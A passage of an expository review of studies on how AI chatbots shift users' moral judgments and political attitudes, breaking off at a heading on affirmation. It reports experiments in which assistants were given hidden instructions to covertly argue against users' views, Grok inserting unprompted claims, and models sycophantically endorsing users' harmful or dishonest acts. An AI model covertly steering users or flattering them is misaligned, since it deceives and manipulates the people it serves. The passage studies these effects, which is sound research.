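Each participant read eight one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job poorly. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same act again. The chatbot ran on ByteDance's Doubao model. Participants spoke to it aloud in Chinese,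 and it replied in text.

For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating. Its instructions were to lower ratings above 5, raise ratings below 5, and pick a direction at random for ratings of exactly 5. It could bring up the wrongdoer's motives or the pressure he was under to lower a rating, and foreseeable harm or the duties of his role to raise one. It had to do this through questions and comparisons, without revealing its aim. After the other four acts, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Fourteen to sixteen days later, 47 of the 53 participants rated all eight acts again.

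| What the chatbot did | People | Immorality before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatted about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The last row covers fewer people because many participants had given none of the acts a low rating.

Punishment ratings changed less. Taken together, the chatbot's arguments for leniency and strictness had a small immediate effect that was no longer detectable two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, participants did not recommend detectably lighter punishment at either point, and when it argued for strictness, they recommended harsher punishment only at the follow-up.

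### Why extreme ratings drift back

Suppose a participant would usually rate the manager's favouritism at 6.5, but gives it an 8 because her own boss has just promoted his nephew. On another day she will probably answer closer to 6.5, whether or not she has talked to a chatbot. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), the effect is more noticeable when measurements contain more error, and when researchers follow up only a subgroup selected by its first score. The Hong Kong chatbot also selected ratings by their first score. It argued for lowering high ratings and raising low ones, so regression would have moved both in the direction it argued for.

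Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, showed how easily regression to the mean can look like influence. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces, and rated them again half an hour later. A computer gave each face an invented group rating but never showed it to the students. The standard analysis still made it appear that the students had conformed to the group ratings. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared only faces that had started with similar ratings.

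How much regression to expect depends on how closely people's second ratings follow their first. If *m* is the average rating and *r* is the correlation between the two ratings, and the spread of ratings stays the same, the expected second rating is

$$m + r\,(\text{first rating} - m)$$

Teng and colleagues do not report *r* for their acts, but *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* provides a reasonable guess. In that study, 288 adults judged six life-and-death dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and nobody tried to influence them in between. The correlation averaged 0.66, and 49 percent of the ratings changed. Taking 0.66 for *r* and the control average of 5.58 for *m*, the ratings that started at 7.48 should come back at

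$$5.58 + 0.66 \times (7.48 - 5.58) \approx 6.83$$

The actual follow-up average was 6.81, so under these assumptions regression could account for the whole two-week drop.

The match is partly luck. If *r* were 0.8, regression would explain a little over half of the drop. Differences between the acts would also shrink the estimate. If nearly everyone thought the teacher's behaviour was worse than the other acts, high ratings of it would fall only toward its own, higher average. In a pilot survey, the eight acts had almost equal averages, from 4.57 to 4.90, which suggests that such differences would shrink the estimate only slightly. However, the pilot raters were different people and gave lower ratings overall.

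Regression to the mean explains less of the other results. With the same *r*, and the control average of 5.40 for the 26 people concerned, regression alone would have raised the ratings that started at 3.19 to about 3.94, but they reached 4.67. Regression also can't easily explain the immediate changes, since most people can remember a rating they gave five minutes earlier.

The flat control average does not rule out changes in individual ratings. It combines high and low ratings and began close to the middle of the scale, so high ratings could have fallen and low ones risen by similar amounts. Teng and colleagues' overall index of persuasion has the same weakness. It counts any move in the chatbot's direction as positive for the acts the chatbot discussed, but for the control acts, rises and falls offset each other.

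### What the matched controls rule out

Teng and colleagues addressed this problem in their supplement by splitting the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below 5, which gave each set of persuaded ratings a fairer comparison. The persuaded ratings changed from just before the chat to just after it, while the matched control ratings did not. This is good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect, although the result for leniency was only just within the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.045).

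The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Between the end of the chat and the follow-up, the high control ratings fell, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion lasted, but the same pattern would appear if the control ratings were falling to the level of the persuaded ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both sets of ratings start at 7.5. The chatbot lowers one set to 7.0 during the session, and it stays there. The other set stays at 7.5 during the session and drifts to 7.0 over the next two weeks. The chatbot has then made no lasting difference, because both sets end at 7.0.

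Ruling this out would require comparing the change from the first rating to the follow-up in both sets. The supplement does not include that comparison or how far the high controls' ratings fell. There is also no good evidence for Teng and colleagues' suggestion that the effect grew over the two weeks, because the difference between the ratings right after the chat and at follow-up was small enough to be chance.

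Regression toward the mean and real influence can both affect the same results. *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity* (Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons, 2015) used a control group to re-examine the kind of conformity experiment that Yu and Chen criticised. Regression had distorted the results, but some social influence remained.

The cause of the immediate effect is also uncertain. The persuasive chatbot asked participants to explain their ratings and consider other aspects of the act, while the neutral one talked about pets. Thinking about an act for five minutes might make an extreme judgment more moderate even without persuasion. Since the persuasive chatbot nearly always pushed toward the middle of the scale, the experiment cannot separate the effect of persuasion from that of reflection. A better design would choose the direction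 at random for every rating, so that the chatbot sometimes tried to turn a 7 into a 9.

### Experiments that assigned the advice at random

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment in which US adults read an answer from ChatGPT that argued either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. They then judged a trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger onto the track. Among participants who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63 percent approved of pushing the stranger after reading an argument for the sacrifice, compared with 25 percent after reading one against it. Regression to the mean cannot explain the results, because participants gave no first rating and the researchers assigned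 the advice at random.

Two years later, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, reported a replication with 1,269 participants, in which the figures were 70 and 27 percent. When the researchers deleted ChatGPT's arguments and left only its recommendation, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. The researchers suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it. The result casts some doubt on Teng and colleagues' suggestion that chatbots persuade by tailoring arguments more precisely than people can, though the effect of a one-line recommendation might wear off sooner than that of an argument.

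Krügel and colleagues probably overestimated the effect, because they analysed only people who could later identify both the advice and its source (767 of 1,851 in the 2023 study). People who forgot the advice may be the ones it influenced least. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that advice changed judgments in Japan about diverting the trolley with a switch, but had no detectable effect on judgments about pushing someone off a bridge. Ikeda suggests that decisions based on strong negative feelings are harder to influence, but that does not explain why Americans changed their minds so readily about the bridge.

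When a chatbot always argues against a person's first answer, as in the Hong Kong study, some people would have reversed their answers anyway. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) gave 130 people in Japan a ChatGPT argument against their first answers, and 37 percent reversed their judgment of the bridge case. The study had no comparison group that received no counterargument. However, in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, only 10 percent of people crossed the midpoint of the scale on the same dilemma after a week without any intervention. Tamura and colleagues' scale had no midpoint, but even if people who moved onto or off the midpoint are also counted, the figure rises to only 22 percent. The counterarguments therefore probably had some effect, especially since people who were less confident in their first judgment were more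 likely to reverse it.

None of these experiments tested whether the changes lasted. The best evidence on that comes from *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 124 people were randomly assigned to discuss twenty moral dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from overall consequences. Both chatbots were built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants judged the same dilemmas alone a week before the discussion and again two weeks after it.

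In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm overall. In the other ten, a similar act does more harm than good, so both ways of reasoning reject it. If a person rejects a share *i* of the acts that do more good and a share *c* of the acts that do more harm, her two scores are

$$U = c - i \qquad\qquad D = \frac{i}{1-U}$$

*U* measures how much she responds to consequences, and *D* measures how strongly she rejects harm when consequences do not determine her judgment. Someone who rejects six of the beneficial acts and nine of the others has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of about 0.86. With separate scores, researchers can tell whether a chatbot strengthened one kind of reasoning or weakened the other.

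Each chatbot strengthened its own kind of reasoning in the people who talked to it. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 SD in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 SD in their attention to consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73 SD. Regression to the mean should affect both groups about equally, because the researchers did not assign the chatbots based on people's first answers. The remaining gaps are therefore much better evidence of a lasting change than the Hong Kong study provides. But the gaps shrank, as the effects of political chats did, which is another reason to doubt that the influence in Hong Kong grew stronger.

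The participants also had far more practice than those in Hong Kong, with about fifty exchanges each. At follow-up they judged the same dilemmas they had discussed, so some may simply have remembered their conclusions. Hearing another side could also undo the change. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, advice from robots changed people's choices temporarily, but people often moved back toward their first preferences when they received alternative input.

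### Whether participants noticed the influence

In Hong Kong, participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. But a person can realise that a chatbot is designed to make her more lenient and still find it pleasant and its points convincing. It is also unclear what "convincing" meant for a chatbot that had talked about cats and dogs. And with only 53 participants, the comparison could have missed a modest difference in ratings. Asking participants what they thought each chatbot was meant to do would have been more informative.

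In 2023, Krügel and colleagues asked participants more directly whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Eighty percent said yes. But the judgments they thought they would have made on their own still depended heavily on which advice they had received, so they clearly underestimated its influence. They expected only 67 percent of other people to have judged the same way without advice. Participants knew they were reading advice, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a chatbot that hides its aim.

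### From judging cases to holding values

As with the death penalty essays, even a lasting change in the Hong Kong ratings would not necessarily mean that participants' values had changed. A participant who had come to care less about fairness should excuse both the manager and a judge who takes a friend's case, and would probably want both punished less. Teng and colleagues did not test whether a conversation about one act changed judgments of others, and the chatbot's arguments for leniency had no detectable effect on how much punishment participants wanted. They note that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and that people may decide on punishment separately from how immoral they think an act is.

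The chatbot made some people stricter about one act and more lenient about another, depending only on their initial view of each act. This makes it even harder to infer a change in their values. The changes could reflect different values for different acts, but they do not show a general shift toward strictness or leniency.

Lyu and colleagues' scores come closer to values because they combine judgments of twenty cases and reflect a general way of weighing harm against benefit. In a second experiment with 274 Americans, the researchers also tested whether the change carried over to topics the chatbots had not discussed. After the dilemmas, participants rated eleven proposed policies, including legal abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership and the use of torture on terrorists. Participants who had talked to the rule-based chatbot were more inclined to follow rules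 (by 0.77 SD) than those who had judged the dilemmas on their own, and this inclination was associated with less support for nearly all the policies. The consequence-based chatbot also changed how people judged the dilemmas, but the researchers found no such link between that change and participants' views on policy.

Opposition to both gun bans and torture does not suggest a move to the political left or right. Lyu and colleagues had predicted that people who focus on avoiding wrongdoing would hesitate to approve any new measure that might be wrong. But their evidence is partly correlational, because they multiplied the chatbot's effect on the inclination to follow rules by the association between that inclination and policy views. People who already disliked interference of any kind might reject both the harmful acts and the policies, which would produce the association without the chatbot.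 Participants also rated the policies in the same session as the dilemmas. A questionnaire on value priorities some weeks later, together with dilemmas that no participant had discussed, would test more directly whether their values had changed.

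## An eight-week trial of an assistant that covertly argued against users' views

In most chatbot experiments so far, the researchers chose what participants would talk about. People who use an assistant at home choose their own topics, and few will raise the subject on which somebody hopes to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans an assistant for everyday use. For some participants, the assistant argued against their view of one policy, but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation.

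Whoever runs an assistant can change its hidden instructions for all users at once. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users can easily spot such blunt insertions, so the researchers tested a subtler approach.

### Twelve weeks with one assistant

The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Their platform looked and worked much like a commercial assistant, with web search and voice. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 by default, but users could switch to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. For four weeks, participants got used to the platform through small paid tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

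The researchers then randomly divided the 3,160 who were still active into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had an assistant with covert instructions to argue against their view.
- 1,106 people had the unmodified assistant.
- 632 people had the unmodified assistant, followed by one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

The policy was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it relates to many everyday subjects. If a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, the covert assistant was to explain UBI in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. A second model checked these insertions and deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. Participants in all three groups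 earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

Like the chatbot in Hong Kong, this assistant argued against each person's starting view, which makes regression to the mean a concern. But Velez and colleagues scored the comparison groups the same way, by how far people moved from their starting view toward the other side, so regression should affect all three groups about equally.

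### How few people the arguments reached

The researchers expected almost everyone in the covert group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economics story to the platform's news digest and suggested questions about money and the economy to its home page. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. Without these additions, reaching that share would have taken another eleven weeks.

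The share of people who heard an argument was below even 60 percent. The assistant brought up UBI in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and it clearly argued its assigned side in only about half of those. When it was supposed to oppose UBI, it often began with the policy's benefits. Over the eight weeks, people in the covert group had an average of 1.2 conversations containing the intended argument.

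The assistant would have had fewer chances to argue against users' views on other political subjects. Abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3 percent and the war in Iran in 0.7 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for economic problems.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

Of the 3,160 participants, 2,566 took the final survey, which measured attitudes to UBI with three questions. The last group then had its openly persuasive conversation while the others chatted about autumn, and everyone answered the questions again.

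| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for, or opposition to, $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the text about UBI in one conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| How much more users felt the assistant was "trying to persuade" them | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

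The 95 percent confidence interval for the covert effect runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to twice the estimate. Velez and colleagues had planned a one-sided test, and the effect was statistically significant on that test (p = 0.025).

The figure of 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect and includes the 40 percent who never encountered UBI. A rough estimate for those who did is

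$$\frac{0.034}{0.60} \approx 0.057 \text{ SD}$$

This assumes that the covert instructions had no effect on anyone unless UBI came up. If they also affected the assistant's answers about taxes or automation, some of the 0.034 would come from people who never saw the term, and 0.057 would be too high. Velez and colleagues estimate 0.068 SD. They divide by 0.51 because, among people who took the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points. By either estimate, the effect per person reached was less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

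The timing favours the open conversation, because its participants answered minutes after it ended, whereas people in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks before. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours, and 0.059 SD among those whose conversations had offered one in the last seven days. Velez and colleagues made these comparisons after seeing the results, and people who talk about the economy the day before a survey may be unusual in other ways. Still, the figures are consistent with a small effect that appears quickly and fades. A second survey four weeks later would have shown how long both effects lasted, but the researchers cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

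Seven weekly surveys also included one UBI question. The differences between groups ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, none was statistically detectable, and they did not visibly grow. This is weak evidence that the effect didn't build up over time, because most of the covert group had not yet encountered UBI after five weeks. Each weekly estimate also had a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04 SD, about as large as the entire effect at the end of the trial.

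### What would happen if the effects added up

A side experiment shows how a larger dose of persuasion might affect attitudes. During the habituation period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, they instructed the assistant to argue that social media benefits mental health and to steer web searches toward supporting evidence. For the others, it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.168 SD, of which 0.101 SD remained three weeks later.

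These figures can replace the invented ones in the earlier calculation about the lawyer's Sunday conversations. There, each week's conversation added *u*, and a share *r* of the accumulated change survived until the next. If 0.101 of 0.168 survives three weeks, and fading is steady, then

$$r = \left(\frac{0.101}{0.168}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.844$$

and weekly conversations of equal strength would level off at

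$$\frac{u}{1-r} = \frac{0.168}{1-0.844} \approx 1.1 \text{ SD}$$

A shift of 1.1 SD would take someone from the middle of the group to above about 86 percent of it. Most of it would arrive quickly. After eight weekly conversations the total would be

$$u \times \frac{1-r^8}{1-r} \approx 0.80 \text{ SD}$$

The covert assistant shifted users' views by 0.034 SD over the same eight weeks. Most of the gap is explained by how rare its persuasive conversations were. With 1.2 per person instead of eight, the same formula gives about 0.12 SD, even if each had been as effective as the chat about social media. A result of 0.034 SD implies that each conversation was also much weaker, with an effect of roughly 0.05 SD. That is plausible because the social media chats were entirely about the subject, whereas a person asking the covert assistant about a tax form got two sentences on UBI at the end.

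The 1.1 SD limit rests on two assumptions, and the data fit one of them, steady fading, fairly well. If the social media effect faded steadily, about 0.04 SD of it should remain after eight weeks and slightly less after nine. The surveys found 0.06 SD at eight weeks and 0.03 SD at nine, and the nine-week effect was too small to distinguish from zero. However, the limit depends heavily on the three-week estimate, which is imprecise. If 40 percent of the effect had remained after three weeks instead of 60 percent, the limit would be about 0.6 SD.

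The assumption that effects add up is much shakier. In the side experiment, participants mainly became less likely to agree that heavy social media use harms young people and that scientists consider it harmful. Their views on banning it for under-16s did not detectably change. A person can learn only once that the research on social media is more mixed than she thought, so a second conversation making the same point might only remind her of it.

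Velez and colleagues tested whether having more persuasive conversations shifted people's attitudes more. They used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the covert assistant would find an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the first group's attitudes shifted no further than the second's. The researchers take this as a sign that the message had little effect even when people received it, but the trial was too small to establish that. If the effect had been exactly proportional to the number of conversations, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, and the margin of error on that difference was probably close to 0.09 SD.

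### Persuasion in surveys and in ordinary use

The small result came in the same year as the strongest evidence yet of how far AI can shift opinions in a single conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had British adults discuss political issues in writing with either an AI or a person, without telling them which. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours each.

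The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were accurate. An assistant that has to stay unnoticed loses most of this advantage, because users would notice thirty claims about UBI in an answer about a tax form.

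When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect was still detectable, so it is hard to dismiss the original shift as politeness toward the researchers. But a person who has one such conversation and never returns to the subject ends up close to their original view.

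For laboratory persuasion to carry over into daily life, people must both receive a message and accept it, a distinction made in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). Survey experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to take part. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that making an AI persuasive is easy compared with getting people's attention, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He cites Chen and colleagues' estimate that persuading a voter would cost $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. That gap is much smaller than the one between the AI and the debaters. Even *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reported large effects that helped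 cause the alarm, cautions that people may not choose to sustain demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

A company could try to get around this by raising its subject more often or arguing harder, but Velez and colleagues expect users would notice and leave. Even with their restrained instructions, people in the covert group rated the platform as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it (0.11 SD on each). They sent about as many messages as the others during the trial, but they were being paid to hold conversations, so their message counts don't show that unpaid users would have stayed.

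Openings for an assistant to influence users' views can, however, be more common around an election. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) put conversations about elections or voting at 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude in a week in September, and requests for advice on whom or what to vote for at 0.01 percent. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the share about elections or voting was above 5 percent on Election Day. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures. Many voters have no settled view on these contests, and they bring up the subject themselves, so the assistant need not look for an opening. The trial could not measure this kind of influence because it ended in September and concerned a policy that was on nobody's ballot.

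A shift in attitude is also weak evidence of what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Supplying information about an issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour, such as signing a petition. So the 21-point shift after the open conversation might produce few votes for UBI, and a small average shift in attitude does not prove that nobody's behaviour changed.

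### The trial's limits

Velez and colleagues say several features of their design should have made persuasion easier than usual. They picked an issue on which people hold weak opinions, paid participants to keep talking to the assistant, and altered the platform to create openings for persuasion. They would expect an even smaller effect on a divisive issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the trial could have hidden a larger effect. The researchers deliberately gave the assistant mild instructions and did not train the underlying models to persuade, although such training can make a model more effective. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks. They also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more guarded, as some warnings did in the earlier experiments with political chats.

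The results may also depend on who took part. Fewer than one in a thousand of the voters invited joined the trial, and those who did were more Democratic and voted more often than registered voters overall. In a pilot on Prolific, a paid survey website, one open conversation about UBI moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. The same kind of conversation moved the trial participants by only 0.36 SD. However, they had already answered questions about UBI for weeks, which may have firmed up their opinions, so differences between the two groups may not explain the smaller effect.

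### What a small effect on one policy implies for values

All three survey questions measured attitudes, although one came close to measuring a value by asking whether every citizen should be guaranteed enough income to live on, even if they don't work. Someone who cares a great deal about the welfare of others could still answer no because she expects such a guarantee to fail. A shift of 0.034 SD in attitudes to one policy is therefore no evidence that anyone's values changed. It is also not good evidence that such an assistant couldn't change values, since the main obstacle to persuasion in the trial was that UBI seldom came up.

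Questions that involve people's priorities come up more often. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified a large sample of conversations from March and April and found that about 6 percent asked what the user should do in their own life. A quarter of these concerned work, 12 percent relationships and 11 percent money. People in the covert group held about 65 conversations each in eight weeks, so at that rate they would have asked for such advice about four times, compared with the 1.2 times they saw an argument about UBI. Four is still a small number, but these would be whole conversations about a decision that matters to the user rather than two-sentence asides. The 6 percent also leaves out requests that involve values without asking for advice, such as the lawyer's weekly plan.

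An assistant could slightly favour ambition over family in nearly all of these conversations. It could put the salary first when the woman asks about the job offer, and treat the lawyer's evenings as free time for work. Velez and colleagues point out that steering across many topics would give outside auditors more chances to detect it, by sending the assistant the same prompts over time and checking whether its replies change. This method can detect a bias that somebody introduces later, but not one that was there from the start as an unintended result of training, because the replies would not change.

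The trial also tested only one of the three ways a conversation might affect values. The assistant supplied arguments, but users did not have to explain or defend a view on UBI, and the assistant never affirmed what they already thought. Other researchers have studied the effect of such affirmation over three weeks. Someone who explains the same dilemma to an assistant a dozen times, and is told each time that their instincts are sound, is in a very different position from someone who reads a passing remark against a policy they have hardly considered.

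Every group in the trial used an assistant throughout. If eight weeks of talking to one had made all the participants a little more individualistic, the groups would have changed together, and comparing them would not have revealed the shift. Detecting it would require a group that used no assistant, or used one much less.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had the same difficulty in a trial much closer to everyday advice. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots had access to earlier sessions, some had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and some had no information about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was depended more on how many days they had used it than on whether it had information about them. The researchers attribute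 these changes to repeated exposure. But everyone talked to a chatbot daily and filled in the same surveys, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the conversations from that of taking part in a five-day study about relationships.

They measured how people felt about the chatbot and about seeking advice, not what those people considered important. Closeness could still matter for values, because in the Michael experiments speakers took on the view of a listener they trusted. In the UBI trial, the covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who had not, but this difference could easily be chance.

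## What agreeable assistants do to users' judgments and relationships

The covert assistant in the UBI trial argued against its users' views, but commercial assistants more often take the user's side, sometimes when hardly anyone else would. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often assistants do this and how it affects people who have fallen out with someone. They study "social sycophancy", which means affirming a person's actions or self-image, not only agreeing with her claims. An assistant can therefore flatter a user while contradicting her, for example by telling her she did what was right for her when she has written that she thinks she did something wrong.

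### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models 11,587 queries. Some were general requests for advice, which people had also answered. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where readers had voted against the writer. The rest described harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

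On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, though this figure seems to be in percentage points. On the general requests, people affirmed the user 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models affirmed the writer 51 percent of the time and the human rate was zero by design, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The models also endorsed 47 percent of the harmful or dishonest acts. The rates for the general requests and the harmful acts exclude replies that took no explicit side, so an assistant that usually stays neutral could still score high. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 general requests counted.

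The eleven models, which include GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, all predate October 2025, when Cheng and colleagues posted the first version of the paper. Newer models are still sycophantic, but to very different degrees. In *FIGS* (2026), a test based on longer conversations, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave severely sycophantic answers in 81 of 390 cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 31 of 386 and GPT-6 Astra in 12 of 390. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when users wanted relationship guidance. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy.

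Most such tests access models through the developer interface, and ordinary users may get different answers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared the consumer and developer versions of four models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic. DeepSeek was an exception on one measure, which was how often a model given both sides of the same conflict told each party that they were not in the wrong. It did so in 43 percent of conflicts in the consumer version and 82 percent through the developer interface.

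### Talking over a real quarrel

Cheng and colleagues asked 800 US adults to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic model, which endorsed their actions, or to one that disapproved. Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic model felt 1.04 points (25 percent) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group, and were 0.49 points (10 percent) less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their own behaviour. These effects are roughly 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations, judging by the published margins of error.

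In two experiments, another 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit conflicts. Each read a single reply that either affirmed them or agreed with Reddit readers that they were wrong. The effects were larger than in the live chats, with gaps of 2.04 and 1.53 points in how right people felt. Participants had no history with these conflicts, so a single reply could probably sway them more easily.

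The first vignette experiment also varied whether the reply was warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike. This style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more and thought the reply was better, but the label did not detectably change how the reply affected their judgments.

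One likely reason is that the replies contained a verdict and reasons for it, which a reader can adopt whatever the tone or source. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and changing the tone does not add it. Under a shared reality account, trust in the source should matter more. Participants who considered the adviser objective were affected more strongly, which gives that account a little support, but the researchers had not assigned anyone to see the adviser that way. With about 200 people in each combination of conditions, the experiments could also have missed a moderate effect of style or source.

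The main weakness is that the study compared approval only with disapproval, so the gap could arise because affirmation made people more self-righteous, because criticism made them humbler, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that they had no neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Cheng and Lee, did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, in an additional study of 1,099 people reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot had not detectably increased how much people blamed the other person or made them worse at taking that person's perspective. These measures differ from feeling right or being willing to apologise, but the result suggests that criticism accounts for a good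 part of the original gap.

### Why people prefer the assistant that misleads them

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 percent better in both the vignettes and the live chats. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were about 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A Stanford (2026) news report suggests that people did not notice the flattery partly because the models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use detached, academic language. When a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model called this unconventional but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

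Cheng and colleagues point out that people like to think of themselves as decent, and tend to see a source as fair when its decisions favour them. If so, users will rarely detect sycophancy by asking whether the assistant seems biased, because replies that challenge their views will seem more biased than replies that confirm them.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the preference for sycophantic chatbots more directly. They gave 500 people short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have wanted agreement about their situation more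 than help with it.

This preference has limits. Conlon and Schwardmann had participants make economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to give a stranger, with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be much more sycophantic. They found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. Its flattery may have been too obvious, or people may want less flattery when choosing an investment than after an argument with a sister.

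### Three weeks of affirmation

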